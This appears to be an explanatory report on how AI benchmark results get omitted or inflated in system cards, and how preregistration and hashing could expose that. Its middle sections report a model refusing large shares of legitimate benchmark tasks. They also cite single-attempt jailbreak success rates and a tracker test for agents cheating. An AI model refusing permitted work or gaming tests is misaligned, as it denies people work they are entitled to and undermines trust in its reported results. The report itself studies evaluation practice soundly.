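Averaging across products could hide just as much. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1 scored 94 per cent on suicide and self-harm and 100 per cent on child safety. Its scores without the prompt were lower, and a company that builds on the model without a similar prompt needs to see them.

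For single harmful requests, Anthropic reports an overall rate of harmless responses across 16 policy areas, but separate rates for only a few subjects, such as child safety and disordered eating. The overall rate was 94.67 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 96.34 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances, which has no separate score. If all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, an overall gap of 1.67 points would equal 26.7 points in a single area, and "most" would imply that the illegal substances score fell by more than 13 points. If that area had twice its equal share of the prompts, the score need only have fallen by more than 6.7 points. The estimate is rough, but it suggests a much larger decline in this area than in the overall rate.

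### Counting the tasks

A reader can use a reported percentage to check how many tasks were counted. Anthropic's test of malicious computer use has 112 tasks, and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 per cent of them, which is 96 tasks. The table gives Sonnet 5 a rate of 84.68 per cent, averaged over two settings. No whole number of refusals out of 112, or out of 224 for both settings together, gives that rate, but 94 out of 111 does. Perhaps one task failed to run. One missing task hardly matters here, but the same check could reveal a larger gap.

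When a developer gives the number of tasks, a reader can calculate how much the excluded ones might matter. The score on the full benchmark would be lowest if the model failed all the excluded tasks and highest if it passed them all.

SWE-bench Verified, which dominated reports on coding ability until early 2026, has 500 tasks in which a model must repair a fault in real open-source software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists 23 tasks that the company left out because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure. It gives the model's score as 54.6 per cent, or 52.1 if the omitted tasks count as failures. The second figure is correct, since 54.6 × 477 ÷ 500 = 52.1.

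OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the same 23 exclusions but gives no such adjusted score. The missing calculation is easy to supply.

| Model | Tasks scored | Published score | Possible score on all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% to 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% to 76.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 500 | 77.9% | 77.9% |

A rival that scored 74 per cent on all 500 tasks could therefore have been ahead of GPT-5 or behind it. OpenAI had published the same list of exclusions with GPT-4.1, so there is little reason to suspect that it chose them to make GPT-5 look better. It also called the 477 tasks a "fixed subset" when it launched GPT-5. By GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI was reporting scores on all 500.

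Anthropic also excluded some tasks, using 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points. It expects a far smaller effect because models had solved 11 of the 16 in earlier public runs. When it removed the excluded tasks from GPT-5 Mini's public result, the score moved from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent.

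A full set of tasks is not always better. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the benchmark. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, so keeping those tasks lowered scores unfairly. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which raised scores.

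The reason for excluding tasks matters more than how many are excluded. For ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds software, Anthropic left out 34 of 200 tasks because the original program itself failed too many of the hidden tests. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6 per cent on the remaining 166. Its score on all 200 could in principle be anywhere from 72.7 to 89.7 per cent, but the rule for excluding tasks did not depend on how Fable 5.1 performed. Anthropic also removed 16 of 1,251 tasks from a legal benchmark because of faulty data, and said it had identified them before testing. This is better than finding the faults afterwards, because a developer may then look harder at the tasks its model failed.

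### Blocked tasks, failed runs and borrowed answers

Developers must also decide what to do when a model refuses a task, a run breaks down or a safety filter blocks it. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a filter blocks ten and the model solves 72 of the other 90. If the developer drops the blocked tasks, the score is 80 per cent. If it counts them as failures, the score is 72 per cent. If it passes them to an older model that solves six, the score is 78 per cent, but that includes the six tasks the older model solved.

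The Fable 5.1 card includes several of these methods. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic gave the model zero for any task where its safeguards intervened. On some other tests, Opus 4.8 took over blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 took over blocked biology tasks. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about old US Treasury documents, answers that ran out of space counted as wrong, although this never happened to Fable 5.1.

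Stricter safeguards may noticeably lower a model's score. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8 per cent. The gap is larger than each score's standard error of about two points.

Readers need to know whether a substitution rate counts runs or turns. In Anthropic's tests of several agents working together on ProgramBench, another model completed fewer than 1 per cent of all turns, but 72 per cent of runs included at least one of those turns. Anthropic advises using the scores from these tests only to compare ways of organising the agents. Independent testers of Fable 5 have also had to handle substituted answers.

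### When the arithmetic fails

The weighted formula needs the number of tasks in each subcategory, which many cards omit. Readers can sometimes find it in the benchmark's documentation, or estimate it from the margin of error. For a simple pass rate p with a 95 per cent margin of e, both written as fractions, the number of tasks is roughly:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Anthropic's election test provides a check on this method. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67 per cent on harmful requests, with a margin of 0.66 points, which implies about 290 prompts. The actual number was 300. For the long conversations about suicide and self-harm, a score of 60 per cent with a margin of 14 points implies between 44 and 51 conversations. That estimate could be too low if many of the conversations came from the same few scenarios and Anthropic widened the margin to account for that.

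Different test settings can cause much larger errors. Suppose the developer in the first example measured the overall score of 82.0 at high reasoning effort, but the scores for A, B and C at low effort. If A, B and C would each have scored three points higher at high effort, the formula would still give 45 for D, but the true score would be 18. The three-point difference becomes a 27-point error because A, B and C together contain nine times as many tasks as D. The formula also fails when subcategories overlap, because it counts a task that belongs to two of them twice.

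Readers can't work out a missing category's result by subtraction if the report gives no overall score. Anthropic published its long-conversation results by category with no combined total, which was more informative than an average. But if it had left surveillance out of that chart, readers could not have calculated the 73 per cent, and they would have needed an earlier card to notice that the category was missing.

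## Using independent results to judge what was left out

When a card gives neither a category's score nor a total from which to calculate it, a reader can look for a score from another source. An outside group may be able to run the missing test, an independent tracker may already list the result, and a statistical method can sometimes predict it from the scores the developer published. All three provide evidence about the model, but they don't show what its developer measured. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of Param2 and Krutrim-2, whose developers may have skipped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, or run it without publishing the results, and an outside run would not show which.

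### Rerunning a missing test

To rerun a test, an outsider needs the questions, the scoring method, access to the same model and money. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent about $2,200 running Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5, more than it had spent on that test for any other model.

Matching the developer's settings is often harder than paying for the run. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) cite earlier findings that repeating a test can move a score by 1 to 3 points. Changing the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and collects the answers, can move it by more than 5.

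A dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a test built from interactive puzzles, shows how settings can affect a comparison. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI used its latest developer interface and two additional settings to get a better result for GPT-5.6 Sol than the test's organisers had. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted general settings that are available to every customer but ruled out software built specially for the benchmark. He thought companies could use different settings if they clearly reported them and the cost.

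An outside group can partly correct for such differences by first repeating a test the developer reported. Suppose Larch, the invented company, reports 92 per cent on fraud, and outsiders get 88 with their own setup. If they then get 71 on the self-harm test missing from Larch's report, the setup probably explains a few points of the gap between 71 and 92, but not all of it.

### Reading a gap between two scores

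Outsiders seldom repeat a developer's tests. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues surveyed 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of them. That leaves about 900 pairs for which a reader can compare two sources.

Organisations that report the same metric often report different scores. The survey has 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9 per cent) the scores differed by more than the survey's 5 per cent threshold. The rate was only 7.2 per cent among all pairs with more than one reporting party, which is a different denominator. Neither percentage is the chance that a developer's score is wrong.

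The threshold is also the same for benchmarks of every size. A difference of 5 points could easily be luck on a test of 50 questions, where it amounts to two or three answers, but it is hard to explain by luck on a test of 5,000, where it amounts to 250.

A gap of about 5 points between a developer's score and an outsider's is therefore a reason to compare their settings. The same caution applies when the developer has left a category out. If Larch reports about 90 per cent for its other categories and an outsider measures 85 for self-harm, which Larch omitted, the change of tester may explain the whole difference. It would be much harder to explain an outside score of 60 that way.

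Independent results are common for safety benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 0.8 per cent of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 per cent for tests of agents. But many safety figures in a system card come from the developer's private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat.

### Why outsiders could not fully test Claude Fable 5

Outsiders also need a model that will attempt the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes in detail how refusals, answers from a weaker model, and Anthropic's data retention terms hindered independent testers when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

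Anthropic's filters screened each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before it reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered the prompts that the filters caught. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Testers who used the developer interface got a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 try the prompt.

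Vals AI, which tests models independently, notes on its *Claude Fable 5* page that refusals were especially common on biology and cybersecurity questions. It published scores with and without the fallback model's help, and did so again in September for *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and test | Other models answer blocked tasks | Blocked tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
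| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond under one scoring method and 94th under the other. The two scores differed by 37.6 points, which is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Opus 4.8 supplied about 40 per cent of the correct answers behind the higher score. The overall index differed by only 0.22 points.

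The Terminal-Bench scores correspond to 227 and 211 passes out of 267. Vals AI says that other models helped with 23 tasks, so those models must have passed 16 of them.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks. It passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. These rates don't show how Fable 5 would have done on the tasks it refused, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

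The refusal rate also depends on the tester's software. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 per cent of the tasks on one biology benchmark with the Pi harness, but only 16.8 per cent with Claude Code. Anthropic can also change the filters, and it revised its system card after changing a safeguard for AI development to pass requests to an Opus model. Testers using the same model name may therefore be measuring different combinations of models and filters.

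Data retention kept some tests from running. InfoQ (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came with a mandatory 30-day retention period. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, protects its private questions by requiring every company whose models it tests to agree to keep none of the data, so it declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June.

The following month, ARC Prize did test another Anthropic model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives scores for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at two levels of reasoning effort, but for ARC-AGI-3 at only one, because testing time was short. Independent tables, like developers' tables, can therefore omit results for innocent reasons.

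These obstacles mainly affect the subjects for which readers most need independent results. If Anthropic had left a biology benchmark out of the Fable 5 card, outsiders could have measured how often the public version refused the benchmark's questions, but not how much biology the underlying model knew.

### What Gray Swan and Epoch AI cover

A reader who can't run a test can look for a tracker that reports the results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers harmful capabilities and behaviour, and in early December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The company sorts its tests into nine risk areas. Four are catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The others are security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private and says it publishes every result.

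The coverage is uneven, however. Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while the one on Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later, has eight. The chemical and biological tests each cover 54 models, while the test for cheating by agents covers 20. A reader looking for a missing subcategory may find that it was tested, but not on the model in question.

Readers also need to check what a percentage measures. For biological misuse, Gray Swan reports 6.2 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the chances that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, so they can't replace a missing score for what the model knows about biology.

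Epoch AI concentrates on capabilities. Its page for Claude Opus 4.7 has an overall index covering 240 models and separate scores for games, mathematics, images, software engineering and factual knowledge. It lists Opus 4.7 at 52 per cent on SimpleQA Verified and Google's February model at 74 per cent. The page has no rows for safety or long documents, and some cells for rival models are marked "n/a".

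An independent tracker may run the right test but not cover the part that the developer left out. For example, Context Arena's ranking of Opus 4.8 on MRCR stopped at 128,000 tokens, so it did not cover the longer contexts missing from the developer's report.

### Predicting a score from the others

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so published scores contain some information about missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 cells in their table, or 23.3 per cent, contain a score. They built a method called BenchPress to predict the rest, which works as follows:

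1. Convert each percentage s to ln(s ÷ (100 − s)). This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 98 to 99 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 51.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that all of them have the same average and spread.
3. Fit the formula below to the known scores, then use it to fill the empty cells.
4. Convert the predictions back to percentages.

predicted score = overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

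The offsets account for models that are generally strong and benchmarks that are generally easy. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark, so the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ can raise the prediction when a model's strengths suit a particular test. The software starts with random values, finds the best numbers for the models while holding the benchmarks' numbers fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. The method is called rank-2 because it uses two products. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried other ranks and found that rank 2 predicted hidden scores best.

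To measure the error, they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 points. Regression, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from its scores on the few others that correlate with it most closely, did about as well but could not predict roughly 16 per cent of the hidden scores for lack of data.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 new models from older models' scores and a few of each new model's own. The median error was 9.20 points with one such score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The last figure understates the error because they counted every revealed score as a prediction with no error. Some of the models had only a little over 20 scores, so with ten revealed, almost half of the errors counted for those models could have been automatic zeros.

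BenchPress is worst at predicting unusual weaknesses, because it assumes that a model will follow the pattern in its other scores and in the scores of similar models. If Larch's model does well on everything Larch reports, and similar models do well on self-harm, the method might predict a self-harm score of 93 per cent. If the true score is 71, nothing in the data would reveal the 22-point error, which is the weakness the reader was looking for.

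The measured errors fit this explanation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were less accurate when a benchmark had few scores, widely spread scores or no other benchmark closely correlated with it, and when a model had no similar model to compare with. A benchmark called Safety and a version of MRCR were among the five with the weakest links to general capability. The table would have no column for a private test that only one developer runs.

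Zeng and Papailiopoulos could check their predictions only against published scores. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tries a newer method on the same data, notes that cells with no score have no true answer to check against. If developers tend to leave out their worst results, those results will on average be lower than BenchPress predicts, and the 4.6-point error will be too low for them.

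A prediction is still useful because it gives readers a score they should have expected. If BenchPress predicts 60 per cent on a missing benchmark, the model may be weak at that kind of task. If it predicts 93 and an outside group measures 71, the group has found a weakness specific to the model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also estimate how reliable each prediction is, and the median error among the fifth rated most reliable was 1.83 points. Outsiders with a small budget could use these estimates to decide which tests to run.

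### Choosing the best of many results

A developer can also improve its reported results by running a test many times and publishing the best score. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that rates models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It let companies test variants privately without having to publish the scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that over three months, Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

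Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that also competes on the leaderboard.

They also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but the paper gives inconsistent results. In its summary, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

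Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and had nothing to do with real ratings. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It planned to label some ratings "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

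Most of the disagreement about size comes down to how much the ratings vary. If all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best rating will on average be too high by:

c × standard error

The best of several equally good variants will, on average, score too high by c standard errors, where c is about 1.5 for ten variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 21 points. If those are 95 per cent margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of ten copies would score about 16 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible with more votes. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, the variants' scores would need a spread of about 65 points.

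Arena is right that the 100-point figure depends on an assumption, and that new votes can correct a lucky rating. Overlapping margins are a weaker defence, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that random variation. Willison objected that an earlier reply from Arena had not addressed the main issue, which was that companies could keep their other scores unpublished. New votes for the released model do not show how the other 26 variants performed.

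The top score in a ranking can be too high even if every developer publishes everything, because the leader is more likely than other models to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that.

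### Choosing the benchmarks

Choosing which benchmarks to report can have a larger effect than choosing between runs. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 methods for forecasting values such as sales or traffic, then looked for selections of datasets that would make each method look good.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
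|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |

With four well-chosen datasets, six of the 13 methods could each appear to be the best. Doubling the number of datasets from three to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent, but 77 per cent of the methods could still reach the top three. These figures show what a determined author could do by selecting datasets, but not how often authors do it.

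*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme demonstration, using a deliberately useless method that deletes the first quarter of each series before comparing it with others. When only 20 favourable datasets are reported, this method beats the standard one on all of them. The paper points out that outsiders usually can't tell whether a researcher chose a subset fairly, before seeing any results.

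### A test for selective reporting

A reader with an independent table of results can test whether a developer's selection of benchmarks looks random. In an invented example, outsiders have tested several models on 40 benchmarks, and one model leads on 12 of them. Its developer reports ten of the 40, including eight on which the model leads. If the developer had picked ten benchmarks at random, the model would have led on three of them on average.

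The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of doing at least this well. There are C(40,10), or 847,660,528, ways to choose ten benchmarks from 40. To include exactly eight leads, the developer must choose eight of the 12 benchmarks where the model leads and two of the 28 where it does not. Adding the cases with nine and ten leads gives:

[C(12,8) × C(28,2) + C(12,9) × C(28,1) + C(12,10)] ÷ C(40,10) = 193,336 ÷ 847,660,528 ≈ 0.00023

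Random choice would produce eight or more leads about 2.3 times in 10,000. Smaller numbers are much less surprising.

| Leads among the ten reported benchmarks | Chance under random choice |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 11.7% |
| 6 or more | 2.6% |
| 7 or more | 0.33% |
| 8 or more | 0.023% |

If 100 developers all chose at random, a reader who checked them would still expect two or three to reach six leads. One such case therefore means little if the reader has searched many reports.

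The result for eight leads is strong evidence that the developer did not choose its benchmarks at random, but no sensible developer would. Suppose that 12 of the 40 benchmarks test coding, the model leads on nine of those, and the developer sells it as a coding tool. If the developer picks ten of the 12 coding benchmarks at random, there is a 45 per cent chance that the model leads on eight or more of them. The developer trained the model for coding and reported coding tests because it sells a coding tool, and it may never have run the 28 non-coding benchmarks.

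Repeating the calculation within each subject, as in the coding example, rules out that explanation. A second check is to compare the ten benchmarks with those in the developer's previous card. If they are the same ten, the developer did not pick them in response to the new model's scores, though it may have trained the model with them in mind. Neither check can establish concealment, because that would require showing what the developer knew about the benchmarks it left out.

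Whoever compiles the independent table should choose the benchmarks without regard to what the developer reported, and the leads it shows should date from about the time the developer published. Small leads may also be luck. Xu and colleagues found that 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified belonged in the leading group because the test could not reliably separate them. Counting how often a model is in the leading group would be safer than counting how often it comes first.

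The test is almost useless when only one safety category is missing. If Larch reports five of its six safety categories and outsiders find that the missing one is the worst, leaving out a category at random would have produced that result one time in six.

### Why funnel plots transfer poorly

Medical researchers also have statistical tests for missing results that need no outside table. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate of a treatment's effect against the study's precision. The results of small studies vary more by chance, so the points should spread out evenly on both sides of the average as precision falls. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the plot is lopsided.

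This requires many studies of roughly the same effect, but a system card usually gives one result for each benchmark, and the benchmarks measure different things. A lopsided plot of a small coding test and a large biology test might only mean that the model is better at coding. Someone could plot many independent measurements of one model on one benchmark, but even a second measurement is rare, as Reuel and colleagues' figure of 98.2 per cent shows.

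Excess-significance tests are also hard to apply to AI developers' reports. They compare the number of studies that found a statistically significant effect with the number expected to, given the studies' sizes and the likely size of the effect. AI developers seldom report significance, and a score of 84 per cent has no natural "no effect" value to compare it with. A model that does well on one evaluation also tends to do well on others, so several good scores are less surprising than several positive trials.

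One idea from medicine that does transfer is the file-drawer number, which is the number of unpublished studies finding no effect that it would take to overturn a published finding. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) adapts this idea by calculating how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-identical variants give a developer fewer chances of getting a high score by luck. In one of the paper's examples, where the variants' scores have a correlation of at least 0.56, a lead remains convincing with up to 17 hidden variants but not with the 27 that Meta tested.

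Yang and Chen applied their method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if its developer had tested only one variant. The third-place model's lead was convincing under that assumption, but not when they assumed three variants. The method can't estimate how many variants a developer tested, so readers still need the developer to disclose the number.

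## How an evaluation suite could be registered in advance

Only the developer knows how many variants or tests it left unpublished, and it can choose what to disclose after seeing the scores. Before it knows any results, a developer can preregister its evaluation suite by making a public or time-stamped record of what it will test, how it will run the tests and which results it will report. An auditor can then compare the system card with that record, much as COMPare compared papers with trial protocols.

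### What to record, and when

Developers test models throughout training and cannot register every experiment. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and registering AI evaluations, suggests stating at the outset which tests will track progress during development and which are for the finished model. The developer would register the final tests before running any of them on the release candidate, the checkpoint it expects to sell.

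| Item | What the developer writes down | What this helps to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Name, version and number of tasks | Tasks dropped from the total |
| Subcategories | Every split that will get its own score, and its size | A weak split hidden in an average |
| Metric | Scoring rule, type of average, treatment of blocked or failed tasks | A switch to a more flattering score |
| Elicitation | Model settings, prompts, tools, computing budget, safeguards on or off | A score from an unusual setting |
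| Runs | How many, and whether the card will give the mean or the best | The best of many attempts presented as typical |
| Threshold | The result that would count as a pass or trigger more safeguards | A bar moved after the result |
| Reporting rule | A promise to publish every listed result or explain its absence | A silent omission |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar aim of defining in advance which results the institute would treat as crossing a threshold for dangerous capability.

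The process would then run as follows:

1. Someone outside the testing team tries to carry out the plan from the written record alone, and the developer fixes whatever is unclear.
2. The developer deposits the plan with an outside service that records the time.
3. It identifies the release candidate, lists any earlier runs of the same tests, and logs the start of each new run.
4. It records every change to the plan, with the date, the reason, and whether anyone had seen results by then.
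5. It publishes the system card with a link to the plan and the list of changes.
6. An auditor matches the card to the plan, entry by entry.

A plan can still have errors and gaps after it has been locked. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of dated figures in Norwegian law, was on the fourth locked version of its plan when AI agents audited the plan. They found a question with a wrong answer key, an exclusion rule that was only a recommendation, hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author, and answer formats that the scoring program could not read. The author dealt with these problems in an addendum before testing any models.

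*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides a template that includes a question about whether researchers have already used their test data. The list of earlier runs is based on that question. An AI developer will often have to answer yes, because it may have tried the same benchmark on an earlier checkpoint. Earlier use does not invalidate the registration if the developer discloses it.

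Recording which results people had seen matters because plans to stay blind can fail. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) reports a registered machine learning experiment in which the researchers planned to keep results hidden until all sixty final checkpoints were ready. Their software evaluated each checkpoint as it finished, so they saw results early. They later corrected a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448. They disclosed both the early look and the correction, so readers can judge whether the first could have influenced the second.

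### A sample entry for five kinds of harm

Suppose Larch, the invented company, registers this entry on 3 March for its fourth model.

| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Suite | Larch Harm Suite 3.0, 1,500 single requests |
| Categories | Fraud, weapons, child safety, harassment and self-harm, with 300 requests each |
| Metric | Percentage of safe responses in each category, and the plain average of the five |
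| Elicitation | Default reasoning effort, no system prompt, all public safeguards on |
| Runs | Three for each request; the card gives the mean |
| Failed runs | Repeat once, then count as unsafe |
| Threshold | 95% in every category |
| Reporting rule | Publish all six figures, or give a reason for each missing one |

Larch starts testing on 5 March and publishes its card on 20 March. An auditor compares the two documents and fills in the last column below.

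| Figure | Registered? | In the card | Auditor's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | 97% | Reported |
| Weapons | Yes | 98% | Reported |
| Child safety | Yes | 96% | Reported |
| Harassment | Yes | 95% | Reported |
| Self-harm | Yes | No figure or reason | Missing, undeclared |
| Surveillance | No | 99% | Added, undeclared |
| Average | Yes, with self-harm | 97%, with surveillance | Changed, undeclared |

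Larch promised five categories and reported five, so an auditor who only counted them would find nothing wrong. The average is also correct for the categories in the card. But the scores for the four registered categories in the card add up to 386, so the average for all five registered categories would have been 97 only if the model had scored 99 on self-harm. With a self-harm score of 71, the average would have been 91.4.

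The auditor's note should give the facts and leave out motives: "Larch registered a self-harm score. The card omits it without explanation and adds surveillance." The auditor then asks Larch for the missing figure or a reason, and records the answer and its date. If Larch replies that it found faulty questions and cancelled the test, the omission counts as declared, but late.

The plan proves that Larch intended to run the self-harm test, but not that it did. This gap would get a 3 on the scale for grading gaps between cards. If Larch's log shows that the test began on 5 March, the grade rises to 4, because the auditor has evidence that Larch ran it.

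The surveillance score may be sound, and Larch may have added it because of a new threat. The auditor still marks it as unregistered because Larch could have tried ten extra categories and reported only the best one. If Larch explained the addition in a sentence in the card, the auditor would change the record to "Added, declared".

*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, includes a table showing the registered test for each hypothesis, the test as run and any deviation. The researchers had registered a plan to exclude empty answers, but in one analysis they gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. They also report that under the registered method, five of the six models met the statistical criterion and GPT-5.2 did not. Without the registration, readers would have had no reason to ask how much GPT-5.2's result depended on its empty answers.

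### Registering secret tests with a hash

If a developer cannot publish a plan because it describes private questions or weapons-related tasks, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string.

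Before hashing the plan, the developer joins it to a long random number called a salt:

commitment = SHA-256(salt followed by plan)

The salt stops outsiders from guessing the plan. Suppose Larch uses a public template and the only secret is which of 20 known tests it has included. There are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible plans, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds and see which one matches. With a secret, random 256-bit salt, a guesser would have to try about 10⁷⁷ salts for each plan.

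Larch sends the commitment to an outside service that records the date. Larch keeps the salt and the exact file, then releases both after publishing the system card so that anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. If the tests have to stay secret, Larch gives the salt and the plan to an auditor instead. The auditor confirms the match and tells the public how many entries the plan contained, how many Larch reported, and how many are missing without a reason.

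If Larch hashes the whole plan as one file, it must later reveal all or none of it. It could instead hash each category separately, with a different salt for each, and have the service timestamp the list of five hashes. Larch could then publish four categories and show the fifth only to an auditor, and readers would still know that a fifth existed.

Someone other than the developer must record when the developer registered its evaluation plan. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of language models that recommend non-existent software packages, published the hash of its plan and a log of 20 later changes. The researchers recorded 13 changes before their first live check of the package registries, six after that check but before they saw results for any group, and one after the analysis. But they kept the plan in a local repository and acknowledge that its dates are "self-attested".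 Readers can confirm that the published plan matches the hash, but they must trust the researchers about when they wrote it.

*norregel* shows how a record can be reliably dated only in part. The author published the main plan on Zenodo, a public research archive, at 16:18:04 on 16 October. The first log containing benchmark questions began less than 13 minutes later, at 16:30:54, but the short gap doesn't matter because Zenodo recorded the publication time. The author saved the list of models on a local computer only ten seconds before that log began and published it the next day, so readers have only the author's word that the list came first.

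### Other plans and earlier runs

A dated hash proves that a plan existed by a certain time and has not been altered since, but not that the developer followed it or had no other plans. If Larch had ten harm categories, it could register ten plans, each omitting a different category, and later reveal only the one that omitted the category with its worst result. A registry could make this harder by listing every commitment under the developer's name with a fixed date for revealing it, and by treating any plan not revealed by then as missing. It would not catch a plan that Larch had registered elsewhere under another name.

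A hash also doesn't rule out earlier runs. Larch could test its model on Monday, use the results to choose which tests to register on Tuesday, and run those tests again on Wednesday.

One remedy is to register the suite before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a trial of this. The researchers first tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 25 March 2026, they registered their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a rule for which future models would qualify. They then tested the six qualifying models that the companies released afterwards. Outsiders can rely on this method because they cannot test an unreleased model without the company's help. A developer has access to its own models months before release, so it would have to register the suite before training produced the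 release candidate and let someone check the training dates.

Another remedy is to count every attempt. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI research agents in which each audit, once started, uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody completes it. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer can make five independent attempts and report only a success, the chance of a false pass is:

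1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

If the plan allows five attempts and sets a pass mark strict enough that each has a 1 per cent chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one lucky pass is at most 5 per cent. The developer gains nothing by abandoning a bad attempt halfway, because it still counts as one of the five, but this rule works only if the auditor learns about every attempt the developer starts.

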